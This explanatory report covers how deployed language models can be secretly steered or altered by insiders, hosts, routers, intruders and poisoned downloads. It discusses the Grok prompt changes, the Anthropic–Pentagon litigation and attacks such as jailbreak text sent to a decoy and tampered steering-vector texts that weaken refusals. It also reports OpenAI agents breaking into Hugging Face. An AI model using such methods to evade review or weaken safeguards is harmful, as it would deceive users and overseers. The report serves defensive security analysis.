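A developer can change a model at any time if it operates the servers the model runs on, though only a few of its employees could do so alone. When another organisation operates the servers, as on the US military's classified networks, the developer may be unable to change the running model. It can then influence the model's behaviour only through what it builds into the next version.

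### Who could make a change alone

To steer a deployed model, someone has to obtain a steering vector, get code into the serving process that adds the vector, and pass whatever approval the company requires. In a large company, different people usually handle these steps. The table shows what each of them could change if nobody else had to approve the change.

| Role | What the job usually requires | What the person could alter alone |
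|---|---|---|
| Serving engineer | Running and configuring code on production servers | Activations, and the copy of the weights in memory |
| Interpretability researcher | Reading and editing activations on research copies | The research copy |
| Release manager | Choosing which weight file and software go live | Which model customers get |
| Product engineer | Editing the system prompt | The model's instructions |
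| Training researcher | Changing training data and code | A future version, once someone releases it |
| Access administrator | Granting permissions to staff | Nothing directly, but this person could take any of the rights above |

Companies divide these jobs differently, and in a small one the same person may do several of them.

The serving engineer has the most direct way to steer the deployed model and may not need an interpretability researcher's help. Code in the worker process can both record and change activations, so the engineer could compute a difference-in-means vector on the production model. The researcher may have hundreds of steering vectors but no way to apply them to customers' conversations, unless the company runs its experiments on the servers that handle those conversations.

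Staff can also misuse models that customers never see. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, researchers who test models often work with "helpful-only" versions that lack the public models' guardrails. A malicious employee could use such a model for a cyberattack, or get a well-behaved one to help steal its own weights. Either could do great harm without changing the answers customers receive.

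### The unauthorised change to Grok

The clearest public case of an unauthorised live change involved a prompt. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible.

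According to xAI, this was a change to text. It affected Grok's activations only in the way any new instruction does, and whoever made it would not have needed a steering vector or any knowledge of the model's layers.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and the company admitted that someone had circumvented it. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock. The promise of new checks suggests that the old process relied on staff following a rule, and that the software would accept a change from someone who ignored it.

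Users had found a similar change to Grok's instructions three months earlier, in February 2025. The instruction told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone at the company for confirmation.

Users found both changes quickly. In February they could get Grok to reveal the instruction, and in May its answers were absurdly off topic. An employee who used a steering vector instead might leave neither clue. The vector adds no text for the model to repeat, and at a well-chosen strength the answers stay fluent and relevant.

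No confirmed case of an employee secretly steering a deployed model has become public. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because steering can leave few traces. But an employee who wants to change a chatbot's answers can usually do so more easily by editing the prompt, as the people at xAI did.

### Safeguards against staff misuse

Companies use four main safeguards against unauthorised changes by their own staff. The most basic is least privilege, which means giving each person only the permissions their job requires, and often only for as long as a task takes. An engineer repairing a server, for example, might get access to that server for two hours. This safeguard is usually weakest in emergencies. A company whose service fails at night can't wait for a committee to approve access, so many companies keep an emergency account that bypasses the normal limits.

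Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before a change takes effect. Suppose that 50 engineers can change the production servers and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting sabotage in a given year. (These figures are invented.) If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If sabotage needs two willing people, the yearly risk is only about 0.12 percent, the chance that the company employs two such people in the same year. But a lone saboteur can also succeed when an honest reviewer misses a harmful change. If reviewers miss one in five, the yearly risk from a lone saboteur is about 1 percent, eight times the risk from a pair. A company would therefore gain more from careful reviewers than from guarding against pairs of saboteurs.

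A steering vector is harder to review carefully than a prompt. Anyone who looked at the sentence added to Grok's prompt could have understood it, but a steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers that a reader can't interpret. The reviewer has to test the model with and without the vector, and will find only the effects that those tests reveal. A company could make review easier by requiring whoever proposes a vector to submit the texts used to compute it, so that the reviewer can recompute the vector and check whether it matches the one submitted.

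Signed builds protect the serving software from changes between review and use. After reviewers approve the source code, a build machine turns it into a program, computes the program's hash and signs the hash with a secret key. Each server checks the signature and starts the program only if its hash matches, so a server would not start a program file that an engineer had edited there.

A signature on the program doesn't cover a configuration file or steering vector that the program loads later, unless the company signs those too. It also doesn't cover a vector that arrives with a request, or code that someone adds to the process after it starts.

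Change logs record who changed what and when. They help investigators work out what happened and may deter staff who know about them, but they don't block changes. xAI could date the change to Grok's prompt to within minutes, which suggests that it had such a record. The engineers who serve the model should not be able to edit the log, since it records their actions too.

All four safeguards were designed for human staff, but AI systems now do some of their work. Transformer reports that Claude writes over 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code. It also describes how a capable model could quietly sabotage the code that researchers use for experiments. If one model drafts a change to the serving software and also summarises it for the reviewer, a second person's approval adds little protection unless that person reads the code.

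### From protecting weights to protecting behaviour

These safeguards are much older than language models. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* was an influential attempt to apply them to AI developers. In it, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues described 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security. They recommended keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and running a programme against insider threats.

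Their main concern was theft, and only some of the measures that prevent theft also prevent steering. Reducing the number of people who can reach the servers helps prevent both, while limiting outgoing data helps prevent only theft.

Determined insiders are a problem even for a company with many security controls. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including two-person authorisation for access to model weights. But it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard's scope, defining them as employees who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. They include the serving engineers, who are best placed to steer a model.

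The exclusion meant that Anthropic did not claim its standard would prevent theft by a determined and skilled member of this group, not that it had no controls on these employees.

### What the rules say about unauthorised modification

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, treats modification of model weights separately from theft. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by staff or outsiders. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include unauthorised access to weights, and their modification or theft, but only if the result is death or bodily injury.

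These provisions cover steering poorly, because steering leaves the weights unmodified and a serving engineer may be authorized to access them. Read literally, they would probably not require a report if an employee secretly steered a chatbot's political answers for a month. A change to the system prompt, like the one at xAI, would not count either. Even serious intrusions can fall below the threshold. Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold as saying that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents seemingly wouldn't qualify under SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois.

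SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The largest developers must report on these risks to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The reports are not public. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that the state laws set no minimum standard for safety practices. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether developers follow their own plans, but not whether the plans are adequate.

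The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. The chapter addresses unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. "Unauthorised access" would cover an employee who breaks into a production server, but it is less clear whether it covers one who has permission to use the server and makes a change that nobody approved.

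### The Pentagon's claim about Anthropic

In 2026, two US courts considered the same question about a whole company. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. It wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk.

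The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the department's reasons, which come from a four-page memorandum of 2 March by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model could "drift", or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

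In a filing two weeks later, the government did not distinguish between these possibilities, which require quite different access. It warned that Anthropic might act "either before or during" operations if it felt that its red lines were being crossed, as quoted in Dawn's *Anthropic AI an 'unacceptable risk' to military, US govt says* (2026). Anthropic would need runtime access to the military's servers to alter the model during an operation, but to alter it beforehand, the company would only have to train a model that behaves as it wishes and have the military install it.

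### What Anthropic can do to a running copy

In April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into a deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*. Newsday reports that Anthropic said in the same filing that it can't manipulate Claude once the model is in classified military networks.

Two Anthropic executives told the California court in declarations that the company's role ends when it hands the model to the department or its main contractor. After that, they said, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the model, and it can't see what users ask. Claude Gov has a safeguard that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't block or change an answer. The ban on autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

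On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found it undisputed that the company had no back-door access to Claude once the model was deployed in a national security system. She also found that the government's record did not explain how Anthropic could technically interfere. By then, the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could disrupt a model during an operation.

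Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which allows a judge to rule without a trial when the parties don't genuinely dispute the important facts. Her finding therefore rests on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut, rather than on an independent inspection of the servers. It is still credible, because a company that can't run code on a classified network can't steer a model there by adding a vector to its activations, however well it understands the model.

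The finding also applies only to this arrangement. Anthropic has access to the servers it runs for commercial customers that it lacks in the military's networks, and it used that access openly for the Golden Gate version of Claude. Anthropic described deployed models as "static", meaning that they don't degrade or change on their own. This is true of the weights, but whoever runs the military's servers could still steer the model. The department's fears were about Anthropic, although the people with the most direct access worked for the department or its contractors.

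### Changes built into the next version

After the government dropped its claim about live interference, its lawyers argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a future model. Michael's memorandum had already mentioned an "unapproved, vendor-side modification".

A developer certainly has this ability. Usually it would act through training, which is how developers teach their models what to refuse in the first place. It could also build a steering vector into the weight file. In many models, the MLP at the end of a layer multiplies an internal vector z by a matrix of weights W and adds a stored vector b:

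MLP output = Wz + b

If the developer replaces b with b + αv, the output becomes

Wz + b + αv

This adds the same αv to the residual stream at every token as live steering at that point would, but requires no steering code on the customer's servers. Some models have no stored vector b, so the developer would have to add one or find another way. The file's hash would change, but it changes with every new version, so a new hash wouldn't reveal the steering. The customer could use the hash to confirm that it was running the file it had tested, but not that the file was harmless.

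The developer has to decide on this change in advance, and the customer can test the result before using it. Unlike someone with live access, the developer can't switch the change on when it dislikes a particular operation. According to Anthropic's declarations, new training data can't change an installed model, and each new model must completely replace the old one. Cloud companies and the department first test the new model with prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

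Judge Lin gave this procedure considerable weight. The government offered no evidence that the tests would miss a hidden change, and it did not claim that its own audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found any wrongdoing. The government also accepted that the department decides when to install a new model. Lin added that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, so the risk was not unique to Anthropic.

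Lin's conclusion about the tests is better supported legally than technically. The government had to provide evidence and didn't, but that doesn't prove the tests would catch a carefully hidden change. Prompts that resemble real tasks show only how the model behaves on those prompts, and a developer intent on deceiving its customer would try to make the change appear on other ones. Lin saw no reason to think that Anthropic would attempt this. She pointed out that the government had kept negotiating with the company after designating it, and was discussing the use of Anthropic's newer Mythos model for sensitive work.

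### Why two courts reached opposite results

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, as Mondaq explains, and challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argues that the second law, like the first, exists to stop deliberate sabotage by hostile actors. On 25 September, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected this argument two to one.

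| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes, it targets sabotage and subversion by an adversary | No |
| Main concern about the model | Hidden changes in future versions | Restrictions built into Claude's design |
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", causing Claude to refuse national security work that the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract. As quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he relied on Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions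 were noble, but considered them irrelevant.

According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic quotes the majority as reading "manipulate", a key word in the second law, to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, training a model to refuse a task can count as manipulation even if the developer does it openly and for good reasons. Lin had read the other law as aimed at covert acts, not public positions on contract terms.

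The majority could also point to actual refusals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks for government users. Lin had considered one such incident from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested the agency thought the limits were malicious. The incident supports the majority's point by showing that built-in restrictions can get in a customer's way, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic secretly altered the model.

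The two rulings are compatible on the technical facts. Katsas wrote about Claude's design, and the majority had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case. Neither court found that Anthropic could change a running model on the military's servers. The majority also did not find that Anthropic had hidden anything in Claude, but it decided that the department's fear was reasonable enough to act on.

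The judges disagree mainly over whether a developer's ordinary power to shape its next model is a supply chain risk. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting the department, defends the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger operations even if the supplier intends no sabotage. If a soldier's software won't carry out a lawful order, the soldier has the same problem whatever the developer's motive.

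The same argument applies to every developer. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit any large language model. MeriTalk reports that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June and was replacing Claude with products from OpenAI and Google. Those companies also decide what their next models will refuse. The department may trust them more, or have better contract terms, but its suppliers still have power over the design.

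Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, disagreeing with the majority over the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes its argument that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance for the full court to settle, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

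## What does a break-in at a hosting company allow?

An outsider who breaks into a hosting company can steer its models only by running code on the machines that compute the answers. Most publicly known intrusions gave the intruder less access than that. Thieves have used other people's API keys, operators of relay services have rewritten text on its way to customers, and intruders have copied stored prompts. But in autumn 2026, two hosts reported that an attacker had got into a server running a model.

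The table orders intrusions by what they yield.

| What the intruder controls | Read other customers' text | Change other customers' answers | Edit activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen API key or an open endpoint | Only what the key's owner has stored, if anything | No | No |
| A store of old prompts | Yes, after the fact | No | No |
| A router or gateway | Yes, as it passes through | Yes, by rewriting text | No |
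| Code on the machine that runs the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the code reaches the worker process |

### One request and three intruders

Suppose a customer uses a router to ask a model, "Should I take this loan?" Suppose also that the toy model from the first section gives this question the state (1, 0.5), which makes "yes" and "no" equally likely. Three intruders each want the answer to be "yes".

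A thief who has stolen the customer's API key can send their own questions and the customer pays for them, but the thief has no access to the customer's questions, which travel separately. If the host sells fine-tuning, the thief could also order a fine-tuned model, but it would have a new name, so the customer's software wouldn't use it.

Another intruder controls the router, which handles the question and the answer as text. This intruder could add "The user can easily afford it" to the question, or replace "no" with "yes" in the answer. The added sentence would change the activations, but the intruder could not choose the new values. The state (1, 0.5) exists only in the memory of the host's worker process, and an ordinary request has no field for adding 2 × (1, 0) to that state.

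The last intruder runs code in the worker to add 2 × (1, 0) to the state, which raises the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.88.

The router is the greater danger for this customer because swapping the word works every time. But swapping makes the customer's copy of the conversation differ from the host's record, while the two still match after steering.

### Stolen keys and open endpoints

Thieves find exposed keys quickly. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 decoy software packages containing keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026), the thieves tested the model keys, left the OpenAI ones alone for weeks and then emptied the accounts. One OpenAI key received 143 requests in under a day, containing over 18 million input tokens. The researchers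 suspect someone had resold the keys in the meantime. Nobody generated text with the keys that had restricted permissions.

Other attackers look for servers that require no key. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) describes scanners that send the question in its title to every address they find, to learn whether a model answers.

The security company Symantec set up a decoy of this kind and received more than 127,000 requests. As Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* reports, one group sent the decoy the complete instructions for an automated attack tool, with about 74 tool definitions and permission to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. They included a long jailbreak, which is text meant to stop a model from refusing. The jailbreak described reading other people's passwords as ordinary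 development work, cast the model as a devoted companion for whom refusing would be a betrayal, and banned words such as "illegal" from the model's replies about code.

An attacker who could edit activations would have had a more direct way to weaken refusals. These operators expected to reach a model only through text, so they had to rely on argument. The decoy didn't carry out their instructions, so the experiment shows what the group tried but not how well it would have worked.

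Thieves had the same limitation two years earlier. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes a test in which the firm Permiso leaked one of its own AWS keys. Within minutes, someone was using it to run a sexual role-play service. The service relied on jailbreaks and made over 75,000 successful requests in two days.

Someone with a key can do more than run up a bill, because the key may give access to models that the public can't use. Krebs on Security's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) quotes a researcher who was concerned that an exposed xAI key gave access to internal models and stayed public for two months. But anyone who found the key could only have queried those models.

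### Routers that rewrite answers

Whoever controls an LLM router can change what other people receive, and some operators do. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* covers a study of 28 paid and 400 free routers, in which one paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. Tool calls are a model's instructions to the customer's software to run a command or install a package. The altered calls kept a valid format, so the software would accept them.

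Nine routers out of 428 is about 2 percent, but a short test could easily miss such behaviour. One router began altering instructions only after 50 requests, and another did so only in sessions where the software ran commands without asking the user. The customer's software cannot check that a tool call matches what the model wrote, so the change could go unnoticed until the command did damage.

Seventeen of the free routers also used fake AWS keys that the researchers had sent through them. They could do this because a router handles requests as readable text. A request may pass through several routers even when the customer chose only one.

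Attackers can compromise a router even if its operator is honest. In March 2026, they got malicious code into the request pipeline of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. Help Net Security reports that the code had access to every request and response on affected systems. A LiteLLM gateway can also hold keys for every model provider it forwards requests to, according to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, so an intruder may collect many providers' keys at once.

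None of this gives an intruder access to activations while the gateway and the model run on separate machines. On a small server that runs both under one account, an intruder might get from the gateway to the worker process that runs the model. A host can reduce this risk by separating the two, which costs little compared with the GPUs.

### Two million planted secrets

The best evidence about break-ins at hosts comes from Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services. They planted unique web addresses and fake credentials in the prompts, including AWS keys for empty accounts. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that any use of a planted key showed which prompt someone had read.

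Dragos concluded that attackers had stolen data from inside three hosts. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that none of the three knew until the researchers told them, and that the earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest case, the thief obtained every request that Dragos had sent to one host during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. Real customers were sending requests through the host at the same time, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the thief copied those too.

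The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran. Those requests never had activations, so the thief must have copied them at or near the gateway, where traffic first arrives. The thief may have had deeper access as well, but the theft didn't require it.

Dragos could detect theft only when a thief used what they had stolen. Suppose that an intruder copies one request in 1,000 and tries half of the keys in them (both figures are invented). Each planted key then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of raising an alarm. With n planted keys, the chance of at least one alarm is

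1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

which is about 10 percent for 200 keys and 63 percent for 2,000. A host where no alarm went off may therefore have had a patient or selective intruder. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* makes the opposite caution: the study does not show that all AI providers disclose their conversations.

Many of the exposures needed no break-in. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes resellers on an AI marketplace who could read and keep customers' prompts with standard logging tools. Dragos found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, according to The Hacker News. The seller used only text to change the model's input, and perhaps its behaviour, without telling users.

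Some of the stolen prompts had been sent under a "zero data retention" setting. OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* defines this as the provider not storing the customer's data for any period. A promise not to store data can't stop an intruder from copying a request as it arrives.

### What the hosts reported

OpenRouter, a large router through which many customers reach these hosts, responded on 22 November by removing three hosts from its platform and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. It said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. By 1 December it had not named the three hosts. Enter.co, a Spanish-language technology site, identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. However, Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos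 has confirmed any names. The three companies published their own accounts, which describe very different events.

The Together AI incident exposed stored text, and the company's notice, *Security event* (2026), concerns some of the prompts that customers submitted in June and July. According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), the company had collected samples of requests for software testing and kept them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in public code, and an outsider used it to download the samples, which included five of the planted credentials. This account does not describe the outsider gaining any control over the servers that ran the models.

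Novita reports a mistake in its routing settings, not an intrusion. From 28 May to 11 November, it sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax, their developer, instead of running them on its own servers. This confidentiality failure also changed who could steer the model, because MiniMax had the access to activations for those requests. A customer who had checked Novita's security would have checked the wrong company. If Novita's account is complete, Dragos's three breached hosts must include at least one company other than these three.

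Phala's case is more serious. According to Enter.co, the company said an attacker had compromised a server handling requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. The attacker also took application credentials from the affected virtual machines. The attacker could probably run code on a machine involved in serving the model, but that code may not have been able to reach the process holding the activations.

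| Host | Kind of failure | Could an outsider run code on a serving machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Published credential for stored prompts | Nothing suggests it |
| Novita | Requests sent to another company | No intruder reported |
| Phala | Compromised server | Probably |

An attacker who can only read stored text can find credentials in it that give further access. Fireworks AI, another host, exposed a key that gave read-only access to data from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes what followed. The data included records of coding sessions, a few of which contained working credentials. The attacker used them to enter Cursor's internal tools, and later used another stolen credential to put a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11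 hours. Cursor says its production environment was unaffected.

### Flaws in the serving engine

The clearest case of an outsider running code beside a model comes from NEAR AI, a host that advertises confidential processing. It reported that in November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source serving engine like vLLM. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) says that the attacker gained code execution on one inference server and could have observed the requests it was processing on 8 November. From there the attacker reached an older internal system and downloaded account details of about 100 users.

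The attacker could also observe confidential requests. NEAR AI uses confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a running program's memory from the company that operates the machine, but the attacker's code ran inside the shielded area. In NEAR AI's words, confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". A host can prove to its customers that it loaded the right engine, but an attacker can still take over that engine if it has a flaw.

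vLLM has had similar flaws. In 2025, its maintainers published advisories on two of them in the connections that carry key-value caches between machines, CVE-2025-32444 and CVE-2025-47277. In both, vLLM unpacked incoming data in a format that can contain commands, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server. They affected only hosts that used particular methods of cache transfer, and the maintainers fixed both.

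A third advisory from that year, CVE-2025-62164, is more worrying because it describes a flaw that could give a customer an insider's access. Some vLLM servers accept ready-made input vectors in place of text, and a malformed vector could crash the server and potentially run the sender's code. Someone with only a stolen API key might therefore have gained the access needed to steer a model on an affected server. The fix was again an update, which protects only the hosts that install it.

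### Flipping bits in shared memory

Someone who shares a GPU with a model may be able to alter it even if the serving engine has no flaws. Repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can disturb neighbouring rows electrically and flip bits in them, an effect known as Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar produced such flips on an NVIDIA workstation card by running programs on the same card as the victim. One flipped bit cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent.

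A single bit can matter this much because of how computers store numbers. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the most significant bit of the exponent multiplies a small number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One weight that large can overwhelm the effect of all the others in its layer.

Crude damage to a model's weights wrecks it, and users would notice at once. To change the model more subtly, an attacker must know the weights and flip particular bits. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson et al., 2024) found that fewer than 25 well-chosen flips could remove refusals from language models with billions of weights. Flipping exactly those bits on a working server is much harder than choosing them.

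Unlike steering, the flips would change a hash of the weights in memory. Error-correcting memory repairs isolated flips, and the Toronto team measured a slowdown of up to 10 percent from switching it on. The simplest protection is to keep strangers from running programs on a GPU that is serving a model. Ordinary API customers can't run programs there anyway.

### From a compromised server to a steered model

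Text leaked in the incidents at these hosts, but no public account of them reports altered answers or activations. The only evidence that the intruders could have steered a model is the access they gained, and that evidence is strong only for NEAR AI and perhaps Phala.

An intruder with code on NEAR AI's server would still have needed permission for that code to alter the worker process, and the code would have had to fit the engine's recorded GPU operations. If the server ran an open-weight model, the steering vector would have been easier to supply, since the intruder could have prepared it in advance. One day of access might be enough only for someone who had prepared on an identical setup.

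The thieves' behaviour also suggests that they wanted credentials more than a way to steer the model. In the largest Dragos case, they tried some AWS keys within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's systems. Stolen credentials stay useful after the host removes the intruder, until their owners replace them. Steering that exists only in a running process ends when the host restarts the server with clean software. Steering would appeal more to an intruder who wanted to influence the model's users, and who would have little reason to touch a planted AWS key.

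An intruder with write access to stored weights could make changes that outlast the break-in. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they reached internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models. If the agents had replaced a popular model file, every host that downloaded it afterwards would have installed the altered version.

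A host that wants to know whether an intruder steered its model must preserve evidence before cleaning up. The added code and the vector may exist only in the memory of the compromised process. Patching and restarting the server is the right way to protect customers, but it would erase that evidence.

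## Can a downloaded vector, plug-in or model file carry a hidden change?

A supply-chain attacker can hide a change in a downloadable vector, plug-in or model file without access to the victim's server. The attacker only has to publish a file that the victim wants to use, or tamper with one on its way to the victim. The victim then installs the file with their own permissions, and the server applies the change as part of its normal work.

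| Carrier | What the attacker controls | What the victim does | Does the weight file's hash change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data behind a vector | The texts used to compute it | Computes or checks the vector and applies it | No |
| Plug-in | A package of code and vectors | Installs it in the serving process | No |
| Model file | The weights, or the code that defines the layers | Loads it in place of the original | Yes, if the attacker alters the weights |

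Researchers have demonstrated attacks through downloaded vectors, plug-ins and model files, in laboratories and on open-weight models. In these demonstrations, the attacker prepares the change on their own copy of the model, so the attacks don't transfer directly to closed models whose weights outsiders don't have.

### Altered texts behind a steering vector

People already share steering vectors. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) points to ready-made vectors for Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on Hugging Face. Users of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, can apply one with a single option. The team says this sharing is still small compared with the sharing of whole models.

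The imagined attacker publishes a bundle containing the source texts, the vector, a recommended strength and a certificate that the vector was computed from the texts. A careful user recomputes the vector, reads the texts and tests whether the vector has the labelled effect. Recomputing the vector would reveal whether the publisher had swapped in a different one, but not whether the texts themselves were the problem.

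For each behaviour, the team used 20 pairs of prompts, with an instruction such as to answer in lower case in only one prompt of each pair. The team left the instruction alone and changed 4 to 6 percent of the remaining tokens, mostly to near-synonyms such as "message" for "letter". The vector is a difference in means over all the texts, so many small changes can add up and turn it towards a direction that weakens refusal.

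The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. The original vectors were nearly perpendicular to the direction that weakens refusal, with cosines no larger than 0.10 in size. After the changes, the average cosines were between 0.22 and 0.59. The lower-case vector on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.48, so its component perpendicular to the refusal-weakening direction still has √(1 − 0.48²), or 88 percent, of the vector's length, which leaves plenty of room for the advertised effect.

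The tests covered four behaviours (Spanish, French, lower case and bold type) on Llama-3.1-8B and on Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google. With the altered vectors, the models complied with 20 to 55 percent of 100 harmful requests. With the original vectors at the same strengths, compliance stayed below 11 percent in seven of the eight tests. Three other language models judged the answers by majority vote, and incoherent answers did not count as compliance.

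In the eighth, the original lower-case vector let through 25 percent on Gemma, which suggests that a strong vector can weaken refusals even if nobody has tampered with it. But it produced lower case only 14 percent of the time, so a user would probably have rejected it anyway.

The other seven vectors passed the obvious check, which is to test whether they have the advertised effect. That effect changed by at most 11 points, and the largest changes were improvements. On harmless questions, the altered "Spanish" vector for Gemma produced Spanish more reliably than the unaltered one.

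### Screening, cleaning and testing a vector

Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed nearly all the altered texts when the team asked it to look for harmful or tampered entries. It flagged 17 of the 960 altered texts, all 128 openly harmful prompts and none of the 320 original texts. Eleven of those 17 came from a single prompt about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, in which the swap had put an unsuitable word next to the mention of the child.

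The screen flagged none of the original texts, so a cautious user could reject any dataset with even one flag. But it raised 17 flags across 24 altered datasets, so at least seven of them had none and would pass. An attacker can also run the same screen first and replace any text it flags.

A better defence is for the user to remove the direction that weakens refusal from the vector before using it, with the same formula that removes a direction from the residual stream. If that direction is (1, 0), an altered vector of (0.48, 0.88) becomes (0, 0.88), which keeps the part that produces the advertised behaviour.

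On average, the operation removed 82 percent of the harmful compliance that the altered vectors added relative to the originals. For example, if harmful compliance were 55 percent with an altered vector and 4 percent with the original, the operation would lower the 55 percent to about 13 percent. It changed the advertised effect by at most nine points and had almost no effect on original vectors.

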